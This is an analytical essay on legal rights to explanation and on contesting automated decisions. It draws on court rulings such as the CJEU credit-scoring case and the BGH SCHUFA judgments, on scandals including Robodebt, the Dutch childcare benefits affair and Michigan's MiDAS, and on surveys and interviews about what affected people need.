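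The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city answered that the agency had done enough. She challenged that decision in the Vienna administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice exactly what the agency had to tell her.

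The Vienna court had already appointed an expert, who said the agency should provide the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

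The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list, but it ruled in February 2025 that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The ruling settles the argument over whether the GDPR contains such a right, as Fresz and colleagues had argued it does. The court held that the right's main purpose is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. The agency therefore has to describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the agency used that data. The agency must explain its system even if it is complicated.

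Handing over the algorithm would not meet this duty. The court held that neither a complex mathematical formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It objected to explanations that people can't follow, so a very simple formula might well be acceptable. Most applicants could understand "we take off 15 points for each missed payment", but they would learn nothing from the weights of a neural network, even though an expert could use them to run the model.

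For credit scores, the court also suggested that a national court could accept as clear enough an explanation that tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and lenders will probably read it as permission to send one. But the court left open which change the explanation should describe, so a lender might still mention income and leave out the stranger's missed payment. The lender would then have trouble showing that the applicant could understand which of her data it had used. To be safe, it could list every input and state how much each would have had to change.

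### Checking that the explanation is true

CK also had reason to doubt the agency's explanation, because it pointed to good credit while the operator had refused her for bad credit. The Vienna court therefore asked whether she must receive enough information to verify the explanation. It feared that a company could otherwise give a false one.

The Court of Justice held that if the contradiction arose merely because the agency had not sent CK the profile it gave the phone operator, she could obtain that profile under her ordinary right to a copy of her data. If the agency had produced two different results, it had to explain the difference. The right to a copy also lets her check whether her data are correct. The law requires the explanation to match the calculation, a property called faithfulness in explanation software. But it gives the affected person no means of measuring faithfulness,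 and the court did not say that CK must be able to test it for herself.

The Court of Justice held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR doesn't let a country settle the question in advance. Austrian law had done so by excluding access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business secret.

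This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company that benefits from it. It also allows partial disclosure. A court could, for instance, show an applicant how many points she lost for each entry in her file but withhold the full table of points, to make it harder for competitors to reconstruct the formula. The weakness is that somebody has to bring the case. CK won a final judgment in 2019, and more than five years later she was still waiting for an explanation of why she was refused a €10 phone contract.

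Other people may get their explanations sooner. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

### SCHUFA's trade secrets before Germany's top civil court

German courts also began to apply the ruling. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to answer a woman's questions about her score. According to the headnotes of LG Bayreuth (2025), the bureau had to explain which inputs affected the result, how, and with what weight, and could not rely on trade secrecy to refuse. Several higher courts required a person to prove much more before she could ask.

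The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, ruled on the question in four cases against SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes one of them. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of every score it had passed on about him in the previous 12 months. Beside each score, it rated kinds of data, such as past payment problems and the length of his credit history, on a scale of plus and minus signs. For enquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter contained no explanation for the range. SCHUFA also gave him a "base score" of 20.22%.

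A man sued the German credit agency SCHUFA for an explanation of his score and lost in Chemnitz. On appeal, the higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him, among other things, how it weighted the criteria that most influenced his score. SCHUFA appealed, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned the order and sent the case back to Dresden.

SCHUFA therefore won, but on a narrow point. The BGH agreed that calculating a score is a decision and that SCHUFA makes it automatically. But it found that the Dresden judges were wrong to treat whether the score had harmed the man as irrelevant. He has a right to an explanation only of scores that a third party relied on decisively when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The right may not cover the base score at all, because SCHUFA says it calculates that score only to inform consumers and never passes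 it on.

The BGH then made that harm much easier to prove, which answered the question left open in 2023. A person has to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that an unfavourable decision about a contract followed soon after. Courts must then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The BGH reasoned that people must be able to use an EU right in practice, and that none of the three parties involved has all the information. It expressly departed from six higher regional courts that had demanded more. It also rejected the objection that banks have a legal duty to assess borrowers themselves, because one can't tell from that duty how much weight the score has in practice.

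The presumption will sometimes be wrong. A bank may receive a mediocre score but refuse the loan because the applicant has just lost her job. SCHUFA would then only have to explain a score that didn't affect the decision. The stricter rule could do more harm, because an applicant who was refused because of her score might never learn anything about it. SCHUFA can also find out what happened much more easily than the applicant can, since the bank is its customer.

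The BGH followed the Court of Justice on trade secrets. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, writes that the judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. Where the right applies, SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind its plus and minus signs and how it weights the kinds of data against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as the widely differing figures for one bank. It doesn't have to supply a complex formula or describe each step of the calculation.

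That duty to explain puzzling results could be especially useful for finding mistakes. The man's scores might have varied because SCHUFA calculates different scores for different kinds of contract, or because someone else's debt was added to his file and later removed. A list of the most important factors might not show which of these had happened, but an explanation of why the scores differed would.

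According to Pfitzer, the BGH found that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of how meaningful a score is, and that the right of access doesn't cover whether a scoring model is scientifically sound. For example, an applicant can learn that the bureau counts a recent change of address heavily against her, but the GDPR doesn't oblige the bureau to show her that people who move default more often. She would need that evidence to argue that the score is wrong even though her file is accurate.

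Hubrig objects that the right now arises only once the damage is done, when the loan has fallen through or somebody else has the flat. Hubrig argues that people should be able to question such systems before they are shut out, and that the BGH has turned a right of self-determination into a way of limiting damage afterwards. The objection is fair for the weights. It is weaker for false records, because people can ask for a copy of their data at any time and have errors corrected. But people who can see that their file lists an old address, and not that the address lowers their score, have little reason to correct it.

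For now, the four claimants have no explanation. They have to reword two requests that the BGH found too vague, and the Dresden court has to examine their scores again.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

Regulators can act without a lawsuit. In August 2026 Uber received a GDPR fine of €825 million over automated deactivations that shut drivers out of the app they use to get work. Rijo connects the fine with Article 22, the rule on solely automated decisions. European data protection authorities have said since 2017 that a token human review doesn't take a decision outside that rule, so a company can't avoid it by having an employee approve whatever its fraud software flags.

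A fine of that size gives other companies a strong reason to appoint a real reviewer. It does less for a driver who has already lost her account, because the money goes to the state and she must still get her deactivation reversed.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers who had sued Uber after it deactivated them on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the judges were not convinced that this was much more than a formality. They ordered Uber to explain the decisions and ruled that trade secrecy was not a sufficient reason to refuse. The dispute shows why the word "solely" in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions causes so much litigation. The drivers could not know what Uber's employees had done, so they depended on a court willing to make Uber prove it.

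### Secret methods in Wisconsin, Houston and Spain

The European cases are about how much a company must explain. Other courts have had to decide whether a public body may act on a score that nobody outside the company that produced it can check.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors connected the car with a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part in it. His pre-sentence report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treated how it weighs factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this denied him due process, because he couldn't challenge a score's accuracy without knowing how the company had calculated it.

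The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in 2016, noting that he had seen the report and could check the answers and public records used to calculate his scores. It allowed judges to keep using COMPAS as long as it didn't determine the sentence, and required future reports to carry written warnings, including one that the method was secret. In effect, Loomis could check his data for errors but not the formula. If COMPAS had overstated the risk for people like him, his score would have been wrong even with accurate data, and he could not have shown it.

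In a separate opinion, one judge, Shirley Abrahamson, called the judges' own lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". They had asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) instead attributes the phrase to the court and applies it to the opacity of COMPAS.

A federal judge in Texas reached a very different result in 2017, when he allowed a due process claim by Houston teachers to go to trial. The school district had dismissed teachers partly on the basis of a statistical estimate of how much each one had improved pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated these scores and kept its equations and code secret, even from the district. The judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. He was also troubled that the district didn't promptly correct mistakes it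 knew about, because recalculating one teacher's score could change all the others.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He reasoned that when a public body makes important decisions about jobs with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to end the policy and let the algorithm stay secret. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. This helped the teachers more than an explanation would have, and they got it without learning how SAS had scored them.

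The Houston teachers and Loomis had much the same complaint, but the Wisconsin judges saw COMPAS as one consideration among several, while the Houston scores could lead to a teacher losing her job. European judges also consider how strongly a bank drew on a score. An organisation that wants to keep its method secret therefore has good reason to insist that the score didn't matter much, and the person affected can seldom prove otherwise without help like the BGH's presumption.

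In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court went further than either American court and ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, had found that the program turned away people who were entitled to the discount, and had been asking for the code since 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court gave more weight to the public's interest in checking a program that decides on people's rights.

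The court order requiring a government to publish BOSCO's code is compatible with the Court of Justice's earlier ruling that an algorithm is no explanation. The Court of Justice was considering what CK could understand, while Civio wanted the code for programmers and lawyers to inspect. BOSCO also applies fixed legal rules, so an expert can compare each line with the regulation and find where they differ. A credit model has no such text for comparison, and even its full code would not show whether a bureau is right to take off 15 points for a missed payment.

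### Stewart's review of 168 cases

Individual rulings can't show how often access to evidence affects the outcome. Stewart collected 168 disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, most of them American, and recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained. Full access meant the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant outputs or visible patterns without the inputs or the logic. Stewart counted challengers as winning if they obtained a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

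| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still pending | Won, as a share of resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with access to at least some of the evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without any won one of 11. In that one case, an anti-fraud system had locked people in California out of unemployment benefits, and the state reversed the lockouts after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

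Stewart also recorded how well the organisations had explained their decisions. Challengers with access won 94% of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none at all. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost. This fits the argument that an explanation alone is a poor basis for contesting a decision, though four cases are very few.

The gap between 93% and 9% is too large to be chance. If the 11 cases without access were a random sample, the true success rate for such cases would be unlikely to exceed about 41%. The main problem is selection, and Stewart says the pattern almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and which of those get access. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, and challengers who gain access and find nothing wrong may quietly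 drop the case.

This could produce most of the gap Stewart found, even if the evidence never changed a result. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 strong cases and 100 weak ones, and that strong cases win 95% of the time and weak ones 5%, with or without access. If judges grant access in 90 of the strong cases and ten of the weak ones, challengers with access win 86% of their cases and those without win 14%.

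Two features of the method probably widened the gap further. From regulators' records, Stewart included only consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings. These are mostly wins by definition, and regulators' investigative powers give them access in nearly every case. Stewart also counted challengers in borderline cases as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system and no access if their claims were general, but specific claims are more likely to win regardless of access.

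Stewart coded all the cases alone. Two weeks later, Stewart recoded 50 of them and gave the same answer on access in 47, which shows consistency but not that another lawyer would agree. Some of the entries are doubtful. CK is listed as a challenger who had full access and won, but at the time of the Court of Justice's ruling she had received a misleading score and a remark about equal weighting. The category of wins is also broad enough to include a $25 million settlement with the food delivery company Grubhub over hidden fees, which has little to do with a person who wants a refusal reversed.

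The data are weakest for the group without access. The number of resolved cases is 11 in the main results, 13 in the comparison of explanations and 14 in the appendix. Five of the 13 losses in the appendix ended for reasons other than lack of evidence. Three drivers for Uber and Lyft had signed arbitration clauses, and in two other disputes the Federal Trade Commission never acted on a complaint. Another 17 cases without access are still pending. If challengers won all of them, the success rate would rise from 9% to 64%, and if they lost them all, it would fall to 4%.

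All six cases against online platforms failed, although Stewart records full access in each. In some, victims of terrorism blamed recommendation algorithms for spreading extremist content. Stewart attributes all six losses to Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and concludes that evidence is necessary but not enough. The conclusion is sensible, but these cases don't demonstrate it well. Judges dismissed all six before the parties exchanged evidence, and assumed that the claimants' account of the algorithms was true. In the case against Twitter, the Supreme Court relied on the limits of anti-terrorism law, not Section 230.

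The platform cases establish that a challenger can lose even when the judge accepts everything she says about how the system works. Similarly, a refused borrower in the United States could prove that her record is false and still not get the loan, because the lender has no duty to reconsider.

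## Appeal records, interviews and case reports from systems in use

Stewart counted disputes that had already reached a court, a regulator or the press. Most people who disagree with an automated decision give up well before that. Inquiries, audits and lawsuits over four government systems, in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Arkansas, recorded where in the process people got stuck. Only the Dutch system used machine learning, and even there a simple repayment rule caused most of the harm.

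### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services pursued people it suspected of having been overpaid social security, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Its software took a person's pay from tax records, divided it evenly over the fortnights of the year (or of the period the employer had given), and compared the average with the income they had reported at the time. If the average was higher and the person didn't explain the difference, the department raised a debt.

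Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and correctly reports no income, so she owes nothing. But the software spreads her annual pay of A$26,000 evenly over the year, which comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the fortnightly benefit is A$600 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, she seems to have been entitled to only A$200. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,200, and the scheme could add a 10% penalty.

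The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found in 2023 that averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with that law. According to *Accountability and justice*, which called for the inquiry, the department raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

The debt notices didn't explain this rule, though one sentence would have been enough. In Parliament of Australia's *Challenging debts*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, one person describes a debt of $3,154.11 that came with no calculation. A lawyer in Brisbane used a freedom of information request to get a client's records, but a team from a leading law firm couldn't make sense of them. The chapter also mentions a legal centre that had no trouble getting the department's calculations for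 its clients, so access evidently depended on knowing what to ask for.

A clear explanation would have helped some people. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes recipients who confirmed online that their pay for the year was correct. Nobody had warned them that the department would then average it. If the letter had said so, they could have objected that they had worked for only part of the year.

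They would still have had to prove it. The department wanted details of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and others wouldn't help. The department told the Senate committee that the burden of proof hadn't changed, because its staff had always asked people for evidence of their income. But under the old process, officers checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, made the employer supply the figures. Robodebt dropped those steps and treated a missing answer as grounds for a debt.

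Many people paid money they didn't believe they owed. A legal service in South Australia got one client's debt reduced from about $14,000 to $7,000. The debt might have fallen further, but the client was exhausted and paid.

Those who persisted could ask for a reassessment, then a formal internal review, and then a hearing at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which is independent of the department. Several tribunal members set debts aside because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those people's debts but kept using averages to calculate everyone else's. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't cite them. An appeal by the department would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* points out, but the department didn't appeal. The official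 who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also failed to stop the scheme. He reported in April 2017 that the debts it raised were accurate, based on the available information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled his investigation. Most of the harm came after his report. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show about 220,000 reviews of people's income before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards.

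Two lawsuits in 2019 forced a change. In the first, the department recalculated the claimant's debt as zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In the second, the Federal Court declared that averaged income couldn't establish a debt. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026), an average of A$3,800 each.

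Robodebt's victims lacked notice, reasons and evidence. The tribunal cases also show that even if a person had all three and the reviewer agreed with her, the review could change only her own debt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

About 583,000 Dutch households received childcare benefit, according to the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and checked some claims later. It chose which claims to check using a machine-learning model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications. Until 2018, the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

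Officials used the model to choose whom to investigate, but it didn't set the amount that parents had to repay. Officials set that amount using an all-or-nothing rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and those who couldn't prove they had paid their full share lost the whole year's benefit. A missing receipt for €100 could therefore lead to a demand for €10,000. Officials also treated many parents as fraudsters and refused them ordinary repayment plans. *The Venice Commission and Transnational Constitutional Advice* describes thousands of parents in this position because of minor paperwork mistakes. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

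Parents who objected often didn't know which document was missing. Some who asked for their files received pages with most of the text blacked out. DutchNews.nl's *Council of Europe slams the Netherlands over benefit scandal failings* (2021) reports criticism of a culture of withholding information.

But a parent who did find out what was missing could still lose in court. For years, until October 2019, the Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the tax authority's view that the law required full repayment. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), argues that the law had never required this, so judges need not have approved the disproportionate demands. Under the court's reading of the law, small mistakes cost parents as much as fraud,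 and an accurate explanation of the risk model wouldn't have changed that reading.

Outsiders gradually uncovered the affair. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, noticed that the tax authority had stopped payments to many families who used the same childminding agency. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament kept asking for documents. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

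In the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), a body of constitutional experts called the failings "serious and systemic" and found that they involved every branch of government. It added that the rule of law did eventually work. That conclusion is generous, because many families had lost their savings or homes by then.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

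In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. It applied fixed rules and did not use machine learning. When an employer's records conflicted with a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire due in ten days. If the claimant didn't reply, or picked certain answers, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

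Claimants who later sued the state's contractors said that MiDAS, much like Robodebt, spread a person's pay over all the weeks of a quarter. Someone who lost her job halfway through therefore seemed to be earning money while she claimed benefits. The questionnaire often went to an online account that the claimant had stopped using when her benefits ended. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. The agency could collect the debt from her wages and tax refunds.

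In 2017, after a federal lawsuit and criticism from the state's auditor, the agency finished checking its fraud findings from this period:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In all, about 44,000 of the 62,784 fraud findings were wrong. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by honest mistake. The agency refunded about $21 million, and the state later agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

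Claimants in Michigan always had 30 days to appeal, but many first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund, long after the deadline. Those who did get the letter learned that they were accused of fraud, but not what they were supposed to have done. The missing element was adequate notice, since a hearing would have exposed many of the mistakes quickly, often with just the claimant's last payslip.

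### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and eating. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of care they needed. The state then told its nurses to fill in a long questionnaire instead, and an algorithm used some of the answers to put each person in one of about two dozen groups, each with a set number of hours. Researchers had derived the groups from data on earlier patients, but the algorithm was a fixed set of rules.

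The programme served about 8,000 people, and nearly half of them lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose case The Verge reported in 2018, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32. Her condition hadn't improved, and neither she nor the nurse who assessed her could tell why her hours had been cut.

It took a lawsuit by lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas to reveal that the software vendor had made mistakes when it programmed the rules. The software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, and it didn't properly account for diabetes. The questionnaire was also flawed. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

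These errors require different evidence. To find the programming mistakes, someone had to compare the software with the published rules. The amputee needed only to see the completed questionnaire. A person whose group was allotted too few hours for her needs would have found no mistake in the software or the questionnaire, so she needed a reviewer who could depart from the algorithm. The nurses had lost that power when the state introduced the algorithm.

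A federal judge ruled that the state's letters didn't explain the cuts well enough. In 2018 a state judge struck down the algorithm because officials hadn't properly consulted the public before adopting it. The second ruling ended the cuts for everyone, although it didn't depend on whether anyone's hours were right.

### How few people appeal, and how many win

Figures on health insurance in the United States suggest that people normally give up without appealing, even outside the four scandals, which might be exceptional. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that the government pays for, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The plans often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In 2023 insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million such requests, according to KFF, a health research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers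 wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

The four-in-five reversal rate covers only the 12% of refusals that people appealed. It may not hold for the other 88%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a helpful doctor or an urgent need. If every refusal were appealed, the share reversed could be anywhere from about 10%, if insurers upheld all of the other 88%, to 98%, if they reversed them all. Narrowing that range would take evidence beyond appeal records.

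A reversal also doesn't prove that the original refusal was a mistake. The doctor may have left out a test result and supplied it with the appeal. In that case, the refusal was reasonable given the documents the insurer had, even though the patient needed the treatment all along.

The best way to measure errors is to check a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. Inspectors from the US health department did this with 250 refusals by 15 large insurers from one week in June 2019. They reported in 2022 that 13% of the requests met Medicare's rules, so the insurers should have approved them. That is far below 82%, but at the 2023 volume it would amount to about 416,000 wrong refusals a year. Insurers reversed about 306,000 refusals on appeal in 2023, and some of those will have become wrong only when new documents arrived. Many patients with a good case therefore probably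 never got their treatment approved.

None of these figures measures AI errors. KFF's data cover every refusal, whether it came from an employee, a simple rule or a trained model, and don't record which. The inspectors attributed many of the mistakes to insurers applying stricter medical criteria than Medicare's or asking for unnecessary documents, and people make such mistakes without software too.

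A low appeal rate is weak evidence that decisions are right. When Australian journalists asked about Robodebt, the department replied that only 0.1% of its online reviews had led to a tribunal case, compared with 0.7% under the old manual process. Over the same period, the tribunal's cases about social security debts of all kinds rose by 29%, from 3,387 to 4,354. The department's figure may have been correct, but the scheme was inaccurate and unlawful. Appeal rates can be low because people don't understand a debt or don't hear of it until a debt collector calls.

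### What people and their advisers ask for

Lui, Lamb and Durodola asked people in the UK what a lender should tell an applicant it has refused. Their *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (2025) reports answers from 62 members of the public and 37 bank employees. Almost all of the public (98%) thought that refused applicants were entitled to an explanation. Their most popular choices for its contents were:

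- a full list of the criteria the bank used (83%)
- a list of the bank's concerns about the application (82%)
- who decided the application (53%)
- the part AI played (43%)

Nine in ten respondents wanted people and AI to decide together. About half thought a person should explain the decision by telephone, and only 7% would accept an explanation from a chatbot.

Surprisingly, 86.5% of the bank employees surveyed agreed that explanations should be mandatory, and just over half thought that a customer's right to one should outweigh the bank's trade secrets. But the least popular item among the staff was a list of the bank's concerns, which the public wanted almost as much as the criteria. That list would be the most useful item for someone contesting a refusal, because it identifies what they have to answer.

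These results are only a rough guide to public opinion. Lui and colleagues recruited the public by email and social media, which tends to attract people interested in the subject. They approached seven banks, but employees of only two took part. Each result rests on a few dozen people. Lui and colleagues defend the sample size by adding the public and bank employees together to get 99, just short of a recommended minimum of 100, but the two groups answered different questionnaires.

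The survey also measured what people want, which may not be what helps them. The public preferred a list of criteria, which resembles the feature list in the FCA's experiment. People missed more errors of logic with that feature list than with the data overview. Lenders could avoid this problem by sending both the list and the overview.

People involved in Robodebt disputes asked for evidence, time and help, none of which a better description of the averaging rule would have provided. Campaigners wanted the government to show how it had calculated each debt and to prove that the person owed it. Legal advisers wanted access to the department's calculator, which disappeared from the website once someone appealed. The Launceston Community Legal Centre had learned that clients had to ask for a "multical" assessment, named after an internal spreadsheet, and separately ask for a pause in repayments.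 Few recipients could have known to ask for either.

Karusala and co-authors (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*. They studied how people pursue land claims in rural India and seek affordable housing in American cities. The study covered public services generally, to learn what algorithmic ones would need. People faced serious obstacles to using their rights and relied on lawyers and charity workers to overcome them. The help was open-ended, since an adviser might have to follow a case through one office after another. Karusala and co-authors call this help "accompaniment", a term from global health. They want agencies to take on more of the burden by preventing wrongful refusals and making the rest easier to contest.

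This is a strong argument against relying on an explanation that someone reads alone at home. But advisers have limited time, and preventing an error usually takes less work than helping people contest it. If the Robodebt system had requested fortnightly pay figures from employers before raising a debt, far fewer people would have needed an adviser.

Experts on regulation see much the same limits. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 of them, some of whom had worked on the EU's AI Act. The experts discussed a model that a French social security agency uses to look for welfare fraud. It is a logistic regression, a simple form of machine learning that adds up weighted facts about a household. It covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for investigation.

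The experts generally thought that people must understand a decision before they can contest it. They also wanted decisions to be justified as well as explained, but most current software supplies only explanations. When asked to advise a woman whom the model had flagged, one expert said "she doesn't stand a chance", because the agency had chosen indicators that counted against people like her and that she could do little to change. If the model had followed all its rules, an explanation of her own case might reveal nothing to object to, so she would need to know whom it flagged overall.

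Several experts therefore preferred collective challenges, such as class actions and campaigns, to individual ones. Robodebt partly supports this view, since the department could settle one case after another and keep using the same method. But one woman brought the case that produced the decisive court declaration. An individual challenge can change a whole system if it ends in a public ruling on the method, which the department had tried to avoid.

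One expert warned that an agency that made contesting easy would be overwhelmed by complaints. If even a tenth of the people the French agency flags objected, it would get 10,000 complaints a year. But the number would depend on how many people it flagged without good reason, which the agency partly controls. The experts also knew much more about explaining a system than about contesting one outside court, such as through mediation. Schmude and colleagues suggest that this is one reason regulation has neglected such methods. All 14 experts worked in Europe, and none spoke as someone the system had flagged, so the interviews are better evidence of how regulators think than of what claimants need.

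### What human reviewers have to work with

Nearly everyone in these studies wants a person to review disputed decisions, and European and British law gives people a right to such a review in some cases. The value of that right depends on how much time, information and authority the reviewer has.

The clearest figure on how long reviewers spend on a claim comes from a 2023 ProPublica investigation of the American insurer Cigna. Cigna used software to find claims where the treatment didn't match a list of approved diagnoses, and company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work. At five minutes a claim, it would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time over those two months. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine care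 and that the reviews happened after patients had been treated. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, and the software only matched codes against a list.

Dutch officials had more time but too little information. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, employees who checked high-risk benefit claims saw the risk score but not the reasons for it. Explanation software might have helped if employees were free to object, because an attribution that listed nationality among the reasons could have alerted them that the model was scoring foreigners as higher risk.

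The Dutch tax authority still uses automated tools to choose whom to check. In a letter about these tools, the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes meaningful human intervention as a safeguard against unfair or discriminatory decisions. The regulator asked to receive a plan for testing the tools by 1 December 2025. *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) confirms that the plan arrived on time. By then, more than five years had passed since the tax authority dropped the childcare model.

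Reviewers in banks may be no better informed. Only seven of the 37 employees in the British survey showed that they knew what type of AI their bank used. Most of the others skipped the question, and some may have had jobs unrelated to lending. But a loan officer who doesn't know which information the software uses can't tell an applicant what was left out.

Even well-informed reviewers need permission to disagree with a system. In 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, had set its staff a target of keeping recovering patients' nursing home stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth says the algorithm only guides care and doesn't decide what the insurer covers. But an employee who often concluded that patients needed another week would soon look like a poor performer under such a target. In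 Robodebt's early months, a leaked memo instructed service centre staff not to process the online reviews and to have people manage their own cases.

Michigan's figures come closest to comparing decisions made with and without human involvement. The error rate was 44% when an employee took part and 85% when none did. Employees may have prevented many mistakes, but they may also have handled cases where fraud was more likely, since the agency didn't assign cases at random. Many of the decisions they took part in were still wrong. An employee can't spot the error when she has only the averaged wages the computer used and no reply from a claimant who never saw the questionnaire.

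## Arguments and proposals for going beyond explanation

Michigan's employees needed payslips, which a better explanation of the state's fraud software would not have given them. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what follows from cases like this. Some still defend a right to an explanation. Others would replace it with a right to a justification, require models that people can read, or let people test the model used to refuse them.

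### Is there a right to an explanation?

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to an explanation of decisions made about them. The argument treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, warranted when it is necessary to protect an important and widely shared interest from a standing threat without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's case to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. Opaque decisions threaten both. An applicant can't dispute a stranger's missed payment wrongly listed on her record if she doesn't know it counted against her, and someone who did miss a payment can't plan for next year without knowing how it affected the decision. Vredenburgh thinks this matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically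 avoid, and that people there should be able to learn how the rules led to a decision and what justifies those rules.

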